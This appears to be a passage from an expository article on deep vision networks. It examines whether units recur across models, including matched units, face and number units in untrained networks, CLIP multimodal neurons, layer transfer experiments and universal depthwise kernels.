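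Dravid and colleagues checked for chance matches in two ways. First, they compared untrained networks, which gave only a marginal number of pairs, with no consistent trend as the networks grew. Second, they kept the trained networks but shuffled the positions of one network's activations, so that the correlations compared responses to different parts of different images. Only about 20 to 100 pairs passed, again without a trend. In practice, chance correlations are evidently far from independent, perhaps because a few unusual units are the closest match for very many others. These controls make it very unlikely that the growth in matches comes from the procedure or from having more units to choose from.

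The capacity model also predicts that shared units should become more selective as networks grow, while the others stay mixed. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most excited a unit, along with its activation maps. They asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses, which would make the unit monosemantic. At each network size, they did this for five groups of 100 shared units and five groups of 100 other units. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion that GPT-5.4 classified as monosemantic rose with size among the shared units and fell among the others.

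They also tested GPT-5.4 by showing it a unit's top 20 images and asking which of ten new images would excite the unit. Five of the ten were the unit's next strongest images, and five came from the half that excited it least. GPT-5.4 was right in 79.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that it can recognise much of what excites a unit, but telling the strongest images from the weakest half is a fairly easy task, and the result doesn't show that its judgements of "one feature" or "several" are correct.

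Showing only the top images also hides what a unit does at moderate activation, where unrelated features may appear. GPT-5.4 judged a smaller proportion of units monosemantic when it saw more images per unit, though the gap between shared and other units stayed about the same. The absolute proportions therefore mean little. The difference between the groups is more reliable, but it still depends on what counts as one feature. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species.

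### What the matching misses

The 2026 study matches each unit with at most one partner, so its method can't find a feature that one network represents with a single unit and another spreads over five. Under the capacity model, this is the usual case. In the example with 10,000 units, the network represents more than 10,000 features, but only about 50 are clean enough to match. Dravid and colleagues caution that shared units don't capture everything two models have in common, which may also include attention or combinations of units.

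The method can also match units that are only similar. In the earlier example of two families of curve detectors 18 degrees apart, every detector has a correlation of about 0.65 with its closest counterparts. Some of these detectors could be each other's best match even though they prefer different curves.

Generated images are a further limitation, because a recogniser may respond to them differently than to photographs. Dravid and colleagues tested this by matching units in OpenCLIP with units in DINOv2 on both kinds of image. Generated images gave about 93 pairs for every 100 from real images, and the two sets of pairs had an intersection over union of about 0.8, so about 86 pairs were in both. The effect seems modest, but the test covers only matches between two recognisers, because a generator can't process a real photograph.

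In one comparison, the set of matched units stabilised only as the number of images approached 50,000. The 2023 dictionaries came from 1,600 images, so some of their pairs might not match in a larger sample, although that study used different models and a looser rule.

The shared units occur at many depths in OpenCLIP, which gives little support to the idea that only early layers converge. They are concentrated in the early layers of one model with 300 million parameters, but the researchers found no pattern that held at every size.

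Correlation also can't separate a feature from what usually accompanies it. *Rosetta Neurons* shows a dog whose tongue is hidden in its mouth, yet a matched pair of units from StyleGAN-XL and DINO is active where the tongue would normally be. The two units may respond to the area around a dog's mouth rather than to tongues. They would still match, but a name based on their usual images would be wrong.

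Removing both units of a pair would be a stronger test than correlation of whether they have the same role. For a pair of tree units, removing the generator's unit should reduce the number of trees in its images, and removing the recogniser's unit should make it worse at recognising scenes with trees. Bau and colleagues did both kinds of experiment, but they chose the units by their labels and didn't establish that they matched across networks. The Rosetta studies matched units across networks but did not remove them.

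## Face and number units, in trained and untrained networks

Dravid and colleagues found almost no matching units in untrained networks. Searches for units that prefer one category of image can give a different result, and for some categories find more units before training than after. Most of the categories in these searches, such as faces or the number of dots in a picture, were not among the labels the networks learned.

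### Number units in an object classifier

Some cells in the monkey brain respond most strongly to a particular number of items, even in monkeys not trained to judge number. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network trained only to classify photographs. The network correctly classified 49.9% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs. They then removed its classification layers and fed the remaining layers pictures of 1 to 30 dots.

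Pictures with more dots usually differ in other ways too, such as how much of the picture the dots cover, so the researchers drew three sets of pictures. In the first, the dots had random sizes and spacing. The second had the same total dot area and density for every number. The third had items of various shapes, with the same outline around the whole group for every number. Each set had seven pictures for each of 16 numbers, for a total of 336 across the three sets.

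Nasr and colleagues counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, whereas most of the studies described so far treat the whole channel as one. By this count, the last convolutional layer, with 768 channels of 7 × 7 positions, has 37,632 units. To find number units, they used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of pictures with the differences within each group. It gives a p-value, the probability of group differences at least this large if the groups had the same average. A unit qualified if its response differed between numbers (p < 0.01) but showed no significant effect of the picture set and no significant interaction, meaning that the effect of number did not detectably change from one set to another.

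By this test, 3,601 units (9.6%) were selective for number. Each responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further from it. About 78% preferred six dots or fewer. The tuning curves became wider as the preferred number grew, but on a logarithmic scale, where 4 is as far from 8 as 8 is from 16, their width was nearly constant. Humans and animals show the same pattern when they judge number, and find it harder to tell 28 dots from 30 than 2 from 4.

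Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the number units carry enough information to compare numbers. They trained a small additional network to decide from these units' responses whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When it was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number was 91% as strong as on correct trials. The information is therefore available, but the original classifier did not have to use it.

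Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found units that respond most to an empty picture and less and less as dots are added. Removing these units specifically impaired judgements of zero. This is better evidence that the network uses the units than a correlation with errors would be, though it concerns number judgements rather than object recognition.

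### A weak criterion

The original analysis used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture set. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated it with 5 to 100 pictures per combination. The proportion of number units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. They concluded that the original result came from testing tens of thousands of units on too few pictures.

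False positives alone don't explain these figures. If no unit responded to number, about 1% of units would pass the test for number by chance, and nearly all of those would pass the other two tests. That gives about 370 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the expected proportion would stay near 1% however many pictures the researchers used.

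A more likely explanation is that the criterion requires two effects to be undetectable, and small effects become detectable with more data. Suppose a unit responds to the first set of pictures with 0.05 more than to the second, and its responses to similar pictures have a standard deviation of 0.4. With seven pictures per combination, each set has 112 pictures, and the difference is about 0.9 standard errors, too little to reach p < 0.01. With 80 pictures per combination, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, so the unit no longer qualifies, even if number affects its response much more than the picture set does.

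So the fall to zero undermines the claim that the units respond to number abstractly, because the original test had too little data to establish that the appearance of the dots made no difference. It doesn't prove that the units ignored number. When Zhang and Wu trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots, about 60% of the units in its last convolutional layer met the criterion even with 100 pictures per combination.

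Even that network did not generalize well to new kinds of pictures. It was 95.6% accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, but only 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more. It remained accurate for one, two and four dots, and most of the loss was at larger numbers. If a network trained to count depends this much on dot size, passing a test on three sets of pictures is poor evidence that an object classifier has an abstract sense of number.

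The second picture set also can't remove every visual cue. If n equal dots share a fixed total area A, their total perimeter is 2√(πAn). Sixteen dots therefore have four times as much edge as one dot, so a unit that adds up edge responses could distinguish the two without representing number. Such a unit would respond differently to the first two sets, but a test with little data might miss the difference.

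In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave deep networks and people the same comparison task, using pictures that let them measure how much features such as area and density contributed to the judgements. Their model reproduced the human pattern of number judgements. They see their results as a way to reconcile the view that people have a specialised number system with the view that they estimate number from such features.

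### Number units without training

Zhang and Wu also applied the original test to a network with random weights and found that 12.8% of units were selective for number, more than in the trained network. These units had tuning curves like those of monkey cells. Zhang and Wu consider this result absurd and conclude that the method is faulty. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result but concluded that a sense of number can arise without learning.

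Noise alone can't explain the tuning curves in untrained networks. If researchers selected units from pure noise because they responded most to eight dots, the average curve would peak at eight and be flat elsewhere. The actual curves decline gradually on both sides of the peak, which means that the units respond to something that changes gradually with number, though it could be a visual cue such as total perimeter.

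Kim, Jang and colleagues explain the tuning by combining units whose response rises with number and units whose response falls. The following table uses invented responses to show how adding one unit of each kind gives a peak:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit R | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling unit F | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| R + F | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
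| R + 2F | 20 | 22 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| 2R + F | 10 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 20 |

The weighted sum of R and F peaks at four dots when the weights are equal, at two when F has the larger weight and at eight when R does. A unit can sharpen the peak by subtracting a constant before ReLU. For example, subtracting 12 from R + F gives 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Random weights produce many such combinations, so a large layer will contain units tuned to different numbers. This mechanism works only if some responses level off as they rise or fall with number. If both responses were straight lines, their sum would be too, and the unit would respond most at one end of the range.

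Nasr and colleagues had tested units whose responses only rise or only fall with number, which they called summation units. Just 0.5% of units in the last layer were summation units, and removing the responses of all summation units left the tuning curves much the same. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation, although *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* attributes it to both research groups. The two findings are compatible if many units rise or fall with number but also respond to the appearance of the dots. Such units would not be classed as summation units but could still contribute to the tuning of later units.

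Some of the untrained networks in these studies retain information from training. In the conference abstract *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues describe making one by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet within each layer. Shuffling destroys the filters but keeps the distribution of weights that training produced. That distribution probably matters little for number units, since Zhang and Wu found them after drawing weights from simple uniform and normal distributions.

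Number units differ between networks. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review, describes a generative network that Stoianov and Zorzi trained on 51,200 black-and-white pictures of up to 32 objects. The responses of its number units rose or fell steadily with number, and no unit preferred a number in between. Results also differ between photographs and dot patterns. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compares trained and untrained AlexNets and finds that the coding of number by groups of units in real scenes depends on experience. This may be because a scene has no obvious items to count until the network has separated objects from the background.

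### Face units in random networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for face units in AlexNets with random weights. They used grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with similar brightness, contrast, size and position. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, again counting each position separately. They classed a unit as a face unit if it responded more to faces than to any other category at p < 0.001, and did not correct for the number of units tested.

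On average, 250 units qualified as face units, or 0.58% of the layer, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks. At this significance level, only about 22 units would respond more to faces than to one other category by chance, and fewer would do so for every category. Testing many units without correction can therefore explain only a small part of the result. The first layer had almost no face units and the second had very few. Changing the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value made little difference.

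The test is still easy for an individual unit to pass. With 200 pictures per category, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough. If responses are normally distributed, a unit at that threshold responds more to a random face than to a random chair only about 59% of the time. Many of the face units were probably more selective than this, because their average selectivity was close to that of face cells in monkeys. The difference from the monkey cells was not significant in one statistical test, but a second test showed that the two groups' distributions differed.

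Baek and colleagues also tested whether the units respond to local parts and whether their preference carries over to new pictures. The units responded much less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, but this control is not fully independent, because the researchers list scrambled faces among the images they used to select the units. The test with new pictures is more convincing. The units responded more to faces from four other collections, including photographs of different people and computer-generated faces, than to other objects. Unlike the number units, the face units passed a test with new stimuli.

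It is less clear that the untrained networks contain face detectors in the sense used for trained ones. If a channel's filter detected faces, its units at every position should prefer them. Baek and colleagues found that selectivity differed between positions of the same channel, and that no single filter accounted for most of the face units. This suggests that the preference depends partly on where a face's light and dark regions fall relative to the unit. The units did tolerate a fairly wide range of shifts and size changes.

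To test whether the face units could be used to detect faces, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell faces from the other pictures. It did about as well with 465 face units from one untrained network as with the entire layer. But a classifier that received only units selective for other categories could also detect faces, because with so few categories, a low response from hand and flower units suggests that the picture is a face. Finding a face is also easier than recognising one. *Challenging the Classical View* tested an untrained network on new views of faces, and the network's features gave 6% to 14% accuracy for a person's identity and near-chance accuracy for facial expressions.

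Faces were not the only category with selective units. When Baek and colleagues repeated the search with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 39 classes had selective units in untrained networks. One was the gazania, a daisy-like flower. To explain which classes have them, the researchers measured how tightly each class clusters in the layer's responses, using

silhouette index = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the typical distance from a picture to the centre of its own class and b is the distance between class centres. No class with an index below 0.036 had selective units. At that value, b is only about 4% larger than a. Above it, classes with tighter clusters tended to have more units, with a correlation of 0.59. A face or a gazania has a simple layout that is similar from picture to picture, and a stack of random filters preserves some of that similarity.

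### Networks that never saw a face

Networks with random weights show which units exist before training, but training on other objects could also create or destroy face units. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet after removing every picture in which a detection program or either of two people found a face, including cartoon and animal-like faces. This left 662,619 of about 1.28 million pictures, in 736 classes.

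The researchers averaged each channel's responses over positions and counted the channel as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to each of 204 kinds of object, after correction for multiple comparisons. This criterion is much stricter than the one for untrained networks. The face-deprived network had two face-selective channels and an ordinary AlexNet had four. Five more face-deprived networks each had one or two, so the result doesn't depend on one particular initialization.

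The channels in the deprived network were much less selective for faces. On average, their response to faces was 1.29 times their response to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the ordinary network's channels responded more strongly to upright ones, as face areas in the human brain do.

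For the following comparison, Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the convolutional layers' responses to pictures that included faces:

| | AlexNet | Face-deprived AlexNet | ResNet-18 | Face-deprived ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Identifying 133 people | 65.9% | 69.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% |

The deprived networks were slightly worse at finding faces but slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that experience with faces makes a network represent them more alike, which helps it separate faces from other objects but makes individuals harder to distinguish. The new classifiers were trained on faces, so the table shows only that the earlier layers can support both tasks without such training.

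Xu and colleagues conclude that selectivity for faces can develop from experience with other objects. They did not report the same test on an untrained network, so some of the selectivity may have existed before training. Baek and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on objects alone doesn't strengthen it. Training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces lowered the average selectivity of their face units, and so did training on ordinary ImageNet, which has faces in some pictures but no face label. Adding a labelled face class raised it. All the trained networks had fewer face units than the untrained ones, but after training with the face class the units were better at detecting faces. Training therefore seems to remove weak face units and, if the task requires detecting faces, sharpen strong ones.

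In one experiment, macaques grew up without seeing faces because their keepers wore masks for a year. Brain scans then showed regions for hands, bodies and scenes but none of the usual face regions, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review by scientists who took part in the experiment. This fits the view that strong face selectivity requires experience, but the scans can't rule out scattered, weakly selective cells like the units in random networks.

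Faces may also need features of their own. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment in which Dobs and colleagues trained one network on faces and another with the same architecture on objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. A network trained on both tasks might therefore do better by dividing its units between them, but it won't necessarily do so. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that separate wiring did not guarantee specialisation in small artificial networks. Specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were scarce.

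### What untrained units do to the argument from recurrence

Recurring units are evidence that networks learned the same thing about the world only to the extent that the units go beyond what untrained networks have. Number units make up 9.6% of the units in an object classifier, but they make up 12.8% in a network with random weights shown the same pictures, so the 9.6% is not evidence of learning.

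Finding face and number units in untrained networks doesn't show that training contributes nothing, because a count doesn't measure how selective the units are or whether they are the same units before and after training. For faces, the evidence for learning is the ratio of 3.63 against 1.29, which compares the same architecture with different pictures. Counting face units would lead to the wrong conclusion that training on faces makes a network worse at detecting them.

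The result is also limited to categories with simple layouts. Random networks had no selective units for 961 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If several trained networks have units for one of those classes, that is still good evidence that the units were learned.

Two units that both prefer faces can still respond differently to the same images, as can two units with the same network dissection label. Matching units by correlation is therefore a stricter test than checking what they prefer. This may be why Baek and colleagues found face units in random networks while Dravid and colleagues found hardly any matches, though the two teams also used different architectures.

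### Person units in CLIP

Random wiring is a much less plausible explanation for units that respond to both a person's photograph and their written name, because the two share no obvious visual layout. In 2005, neuroscientists described such cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in the image half of CLIP. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to the written word "spider". A face unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

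Goh and colleagues studied units in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models. They labelled about 650 images that activated a unit associated with Donald Trump to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The unit also responded, but more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so its response depends on association as well as identity.

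Trump was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined. The models represent most of the people they can recognise with combinations of units instead of a dedicated one. The researchers think that whether a person gets a unit is partly random, but also depends on how often that person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. They suspect that training on data from 2016 instead of 2019 would have produced a Hillary Clinton unit. The recurrence of units for particular people therefore reflects the training data, which may capture a temporary feature of the internet.

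The same limit applies to places. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but that the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across several units or in some more complex form.

Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 units from the layer by eye and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. The researchers relied partly on the images that activated each unit most, so they may have counted some polysemantic units as interpretable.

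Some evidence suggests that such units affect a model's answers. A finance unit in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. The added text also changes other units, so the experiment doesn't isolate this one. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) finds units in a transformer pretrained only on text that respond to the content of images, and shows that directly changing their activations can remove a concept from the caption the system writes.

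## Whether deeper layers are specific to their task

First-layer filters look much the same whatever task a network has learned. The last layer of a classifier is specific to its task, because each of its units stands for one class in the training set. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson asked where between these layers features change from general to specific, and whether the change is sudden or gradual. They call a layer's features general to the extent that a network can use them for a task other than the one they were learned on, so generality depends on the two tasks as well as on the layer.

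### Copying layers from one network to another

Yosinski et al. (2014) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half, reaching an accuracy of 62.5%. They then copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network, called AnB, and froze their weights. The remaining layers started from random weights and learned to classify half B. If A3B is as accurate as a network trained entirely on B, the first three layers suit B as well as they suit A.

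Splitting a network could also reduce accuracy, because its layers learn together and units in one layer may come to rely on the exact form of units in the next. Once some layers are frozen, the new layers above them may not find the same arrangement again, even if the frozen features are ideal for the task. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. To measure it, they built a control, BnB, in which they copied and froze the first n layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B. The frozen features come from the right task, so any loss must come from the split.

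The loss of a transferred network therefore has two parts:

base − AnB = (base − BnB) + (BnB − AnB).

Suppose the base network is right 62% of the time, BnB 58% and AnB 55%. AnB loses 7 points compared with the base network. Of these, 4 come from separating layers that had adapted to each other during training, and 3 come from features that are specific to A.

The researchers did this for every n from 1 to 7, on four random splits and in both directions. They also trained versions in which the copied layers kept learning. Training one network took 9.5 days on a GPU.

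### Where the losses appear

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, so the second layer is general too, at least between these halves. The self-transfer control lost accuracy when the researchers split the network at layers 3 to 6, most at 4 and 5, and was nearly back to normal at 6 and 7. They attribute the recovery to the network having only one or two layers to relearn when it is split near its output.

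"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" tested this by copying the first n layers of a network trained on task A, freezing them, and training the remaining layers on task B. Compared with a network trained only on B, accuracy on B was slightly lower when n was 3 and fell further when n was 4 to 7. A control copied the frozen layers from a network trained on B itself, to measure the loss caused by separating layers that had learned to work together. This separation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features specific to A caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked more specific than they are.

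Random halves of ImageNet are very similar tasks. Each half gets six or seven of the 13 cat-family classes, for example. For a harder test, the researchers put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They sorted most classes using ImageNet's own hierarchy and assigned the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and volcanoes as natural. Copying seven layers between these halves lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 between random halves. They did not report a self-transfer control for the man-made and natural halves. With random halves, accuracy fell little in that control at layer 7, so most of the 25-point drop probably comes from features specific to the original task.

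Features from a distant task were still much better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers had random weights, and it was close to chance with three or more. This is weak evidence against random filters in general, because the network with three random layers failed to converge, and the researchers thought other settings might do much better. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues had found random filters almost as good as learned ones in smaller networks on a smaller dataset.

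Surprisingly, networks whose copied layers kept learning beat a network trained from scratch on the target half, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Self-transferred networks that trained for as long showed no gain. Training on the other half of ImageNet first evidently helped, even after 450,000 further training steps.

Like stitching, a transfer test reveals little about single units. Bau and colleagues found that retrained layers can use random mixtures of units almost as well as the units themselves. A layer could therefore be fully general in the 2014 sense and still share no individual unit with the corresponding layer of another network.

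### What later transfer studies changed

*On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (2018) found that how well each layer transfers depends more on the relation between the two datasets or tasks than on the network's architecture. This agrees with the gap between 8 and 25 points. It also means that the layer where features become specific depends on the choice of tasks.

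The lingering benefit of pretraining may not come from reused features alone. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pretrained networks on images cut into shuffled blocks. Shuffling breaks up the objects but keeps low-level statistics such as the typical range of pixel values. Part of the benefit survived, so a network can gain from pretraining without reusing its object detectors. They also found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close to each other and develop similar features. Two such networks may have inherited a unit they share, so it shouldn't count as a case of recurrence.

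*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that a network with more capacity than its task needs divides into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, arrange the images so that a linear classifier can separate the classes. The later layers, called the tunnel, add little and mostly compress the result. In most experiments, linear classifiers trained on each layer's responses to images from another dataset, such as ten classes of CIFAR-100, were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel and less accurate inside it. The numerical rank of the responses, the number of independent directions they occupy, also fell inside the tunnel.

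A network trained only to tell cats from dogs shows why compression would do this. Its final responses can all lie along one line, with cats at one end and dogs at the other. Those responses could not then be used to tell an indoor photograph from an outdoor one. This explanation also fits the finding that fewer classes in the original task give a longer tunnel. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) identifies the likely cause as neural collapse, in which the responses to all images of a class shrink towards a single point. In this case, the collapse happens well before the last layer.

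On this account, the late layers are specific to their task because they have discarded information, and they need not contain any specialised detectors. Testing a layer with a linear classifier is also stricter than the 2014 test, because the classifier has to use the layer's responses as they are, while the retrained layers of AnB can transform them further.

### Freezing only the spatial kernels

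The 2014 experiment copied all the weights of a layer together. These weights do two jobs, because each one applies both to a position in the filter's neighbourhood and to an input channel. A depthwise-separable network, such as ConvNeXt, gives the jobs to separate steps:

Y_c = K_c ∗ X_c (depthwise), Z_d = Σ_c W_dc · Y_c (pointwise).

In the depthwise step, each channel X_c has its own spatial kernel K_c. The asterisk stands for convolution. The pointwise step, a 1 × 1 convolution, then mixes the channels. With 96 channels and kernels of 7 × 7 pixels, an ordinary convolution needs 49 · 96² = 451,584 weights, while the separable version needs 49 · 96 + 96² = 13,920.

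Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, repeated the man-made and natural split with such a network but copied and froze only the depthwise kernels. The pointwise weights and everything else learned the new task from scratch. With a ConvNeXt Tiny, copying the kernels of all 18 depthwise layers cost nothing:

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy on natural classes |
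|---|---|
| Trained on the natural classes | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled between layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and repeated in all others | 86.9% |

The shuffled and repeated versions should have done much worse if the kernels of deep layers were specialised. Babaiee and colleagues propose that sets of "master key filters" suit visual data in general, and that depthwise kernels tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

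They also moved kernels between seven datasets, using the very small ConvNeXt Femto. The table gives its accuracy on photographs of food and of pets, with frozen kernels from each of the seven sources:

| Source of the kernels | Training images in the source | Accuracy on food | Accuracy on pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 87.6% | 56.0% |
| Food | 75,000 | 87.3% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 86.1% | 63.9% |
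| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 81.8% | 60.0% |
| Pets | 4,000 | 78.2% | 52.4% |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 79.1% | 45.2% |

The pet classifier did better with kernels from food photographs or sketches than with its own. The subject of the images therefore seems to matter less than the amount of training data, though ImageNet, by far the largest source, was not the best one for pets. For every pair of datasets, at least one direction of transfer lost no more than 0.1 points compared with self-transfer. Kernels also transferred between architectures. The ConvNeXt Femto reached 55.5% on pets with kernels from a food-trained HorNet, whose blocks are quite different.

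Networks don't learn equally good kernels from every dataset, which limits the hypothesis. In the table, the food classifier's accuracy was 8 points lower with kernels learned from 2,000 flower photographs. The accuracies for pets are low, at 36.3% with ordinary training, because the network had only about 4,000 pet photographs to learn from. Much of the gain on pets may only reflect the difficulty of learning good kernels from so few photographs.

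Freezing depthwise kernels also leaves nearly all of a network free to learn. A ConvNeXt Tiny has 6,624 of these kernels, with about 325,000 weights in total. Its pointwise layers, which expand the number of channels in each block fourfold and then reduce it again, have about 26 million. In the 2014 experiment, the frozen layers included the weights that mix channels.

### Reducing the kernels to eight

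Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how many different kernels a depthwise-separable network (DS-CNN) needs. They collected the 7 × 7 depthwise kernels from every layer of several published models, subtracted each kernel's mean and scaled it to length 1. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the kernel from it. Finally, they fed evenly spaced numbers to the decoder to produce sets of 50, 25 or 10 typical kernels.

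The next step replaced every kernel f of a trained network with the closest version of a typical kernel x, scaled by a number a and shifted by a number b:

f ≈ a·x + b.

If x has mean 0 and length 1, the best values are a = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ and b = the mean of f. As a one-dimensional example, the kernel f = (1, 2, 6, 2, 1) has a mean of 2.4, so b = 2.4. If the typical kernel is a single peak, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), centring and scaling it gives x = (−0.22, −0.22, 0.89, −0.22, −0.22). Then a is 4.02, and the replacement, ax + b, is (1.5, 1.5, 6, 1.5, 1.5). It keeps 94% of the kernel's variance but loses the difference between the inner and outer neighbours.

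To find the smallest useful set, the researchers ran a greedy search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They started with 50 typical kernels and repeatedly discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, until none were left. Accuracy stayed fairly stable down to about ten kernels and then dropped steeply. The researchers then sampled four more kernels around each of the best ten, searched again, and stopped at eight.

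The following table gives ImageNet accuracy after the replacement, with no further training:

| | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kernels replaced | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original network | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced kernels | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced kernels | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 kernels from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
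| 8 random kernels | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

The Huge model loses only 3.5 points when eight patterns replace 49,632 kernels. The search used only the Tiny model, so the results for Huge and HorNet test whether the eight kernels carry over to other models. A separate search on a smaller ConvNeXt gave a similar set.

The collapse with random kernels shows that the eight kernels from the search resemble what the network had learned, but not that a network couldn't learn to work with other kernels. Ten evenly spaced kernels, all typical of trained networks, did almost as badly in the ConvNeXt models. A trained network's pointwise weights are tuned to particular kernels, so leaving out one important type is enough to ruin the result.

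### Training with fixed kernels

The researchers therefore also trained networks with the eight kernels frozen from the start. Only the shift b remained adjustable, because the pointwise weights can absorb the scale a. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% this way, while the original reached 82.9% with extensive pretraining and 82.5% without it. Fixed kernels clearly helped on small datasets. ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% on pets, 30 points more than with ordinary training, though it was 0.6 points worse on CIFAR-10.

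The researchers did not report a network trained with random frozen kernels, so these trained networks lack the control that the untrained replacement had. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) suggests that such a network might do well. It reports that when all spatial filters stay frozen at their random starting values, the gap to normal training shrinks in architectures that follow each spatial convolution with a 1 × 1 convolution. A 1 × 1 convolution takes a weighted sum of several filters' outputs, which has the same effect as applying the weighted sum of the filters. The kernels (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both blur, but their difference, (1, 0, −1), detects an edge. This may also be part of why random filters failed in 2014, since AlexNet has no 1 × 1 convolutions.

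Something similar applies to a depthwise-separable network, even though each channel has only one kernel. Let h_j be the channels inside one block, and let P_cj be the pointwise weights that turn them into the inputs X_c of the next depthwise step. Leaving out normalisation and the shortcuts around blocks,

Z_d = Σ_j (Σ_c W_dc · P_cj · K_c) ∗ h_j.

The sum in brackets is the filter that the network effectively applies to h_j. It mixes all the kernels in the layer with learned weights. Ninety-six random kernels almost certainly span all 49 dimensions of a 7 × 7 grid, so mixing them can in principle produce any 7 × 7 filter. Good accuracy with eight frozen kernels therefore shows that these eight are enough, but it isn't evidence that they are special.

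### What the eight kernels are

Four of the eight kernels subtract a neighbouring pixel from the central one, each using the neighbour on a different side. Two are wider difference filters, one horizontal and one vertical. The other two are a peak with a slightly negative surround and a narrow bell-shaped blob. Lindeberg and colleagues tested how well the kernels fit scale-space theory, which describes ideal filters using Gaussian curves and their derivatives.

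They treated the absolute values of a kernel's weights as a distribution and computed its centre and its variance in each direction. For the first derivative of a Gaussian of width σ, the variance is 2σ² across the edge and σ² along it, a ratio of 2. The two wide difference filters come close, with ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. A plain difference between adjacent pixels is centred half a pixel from the middle of the grid. The four one-sided kernels are centred 0.56 to 0.69 pixels from the middle, so the match is rougher.

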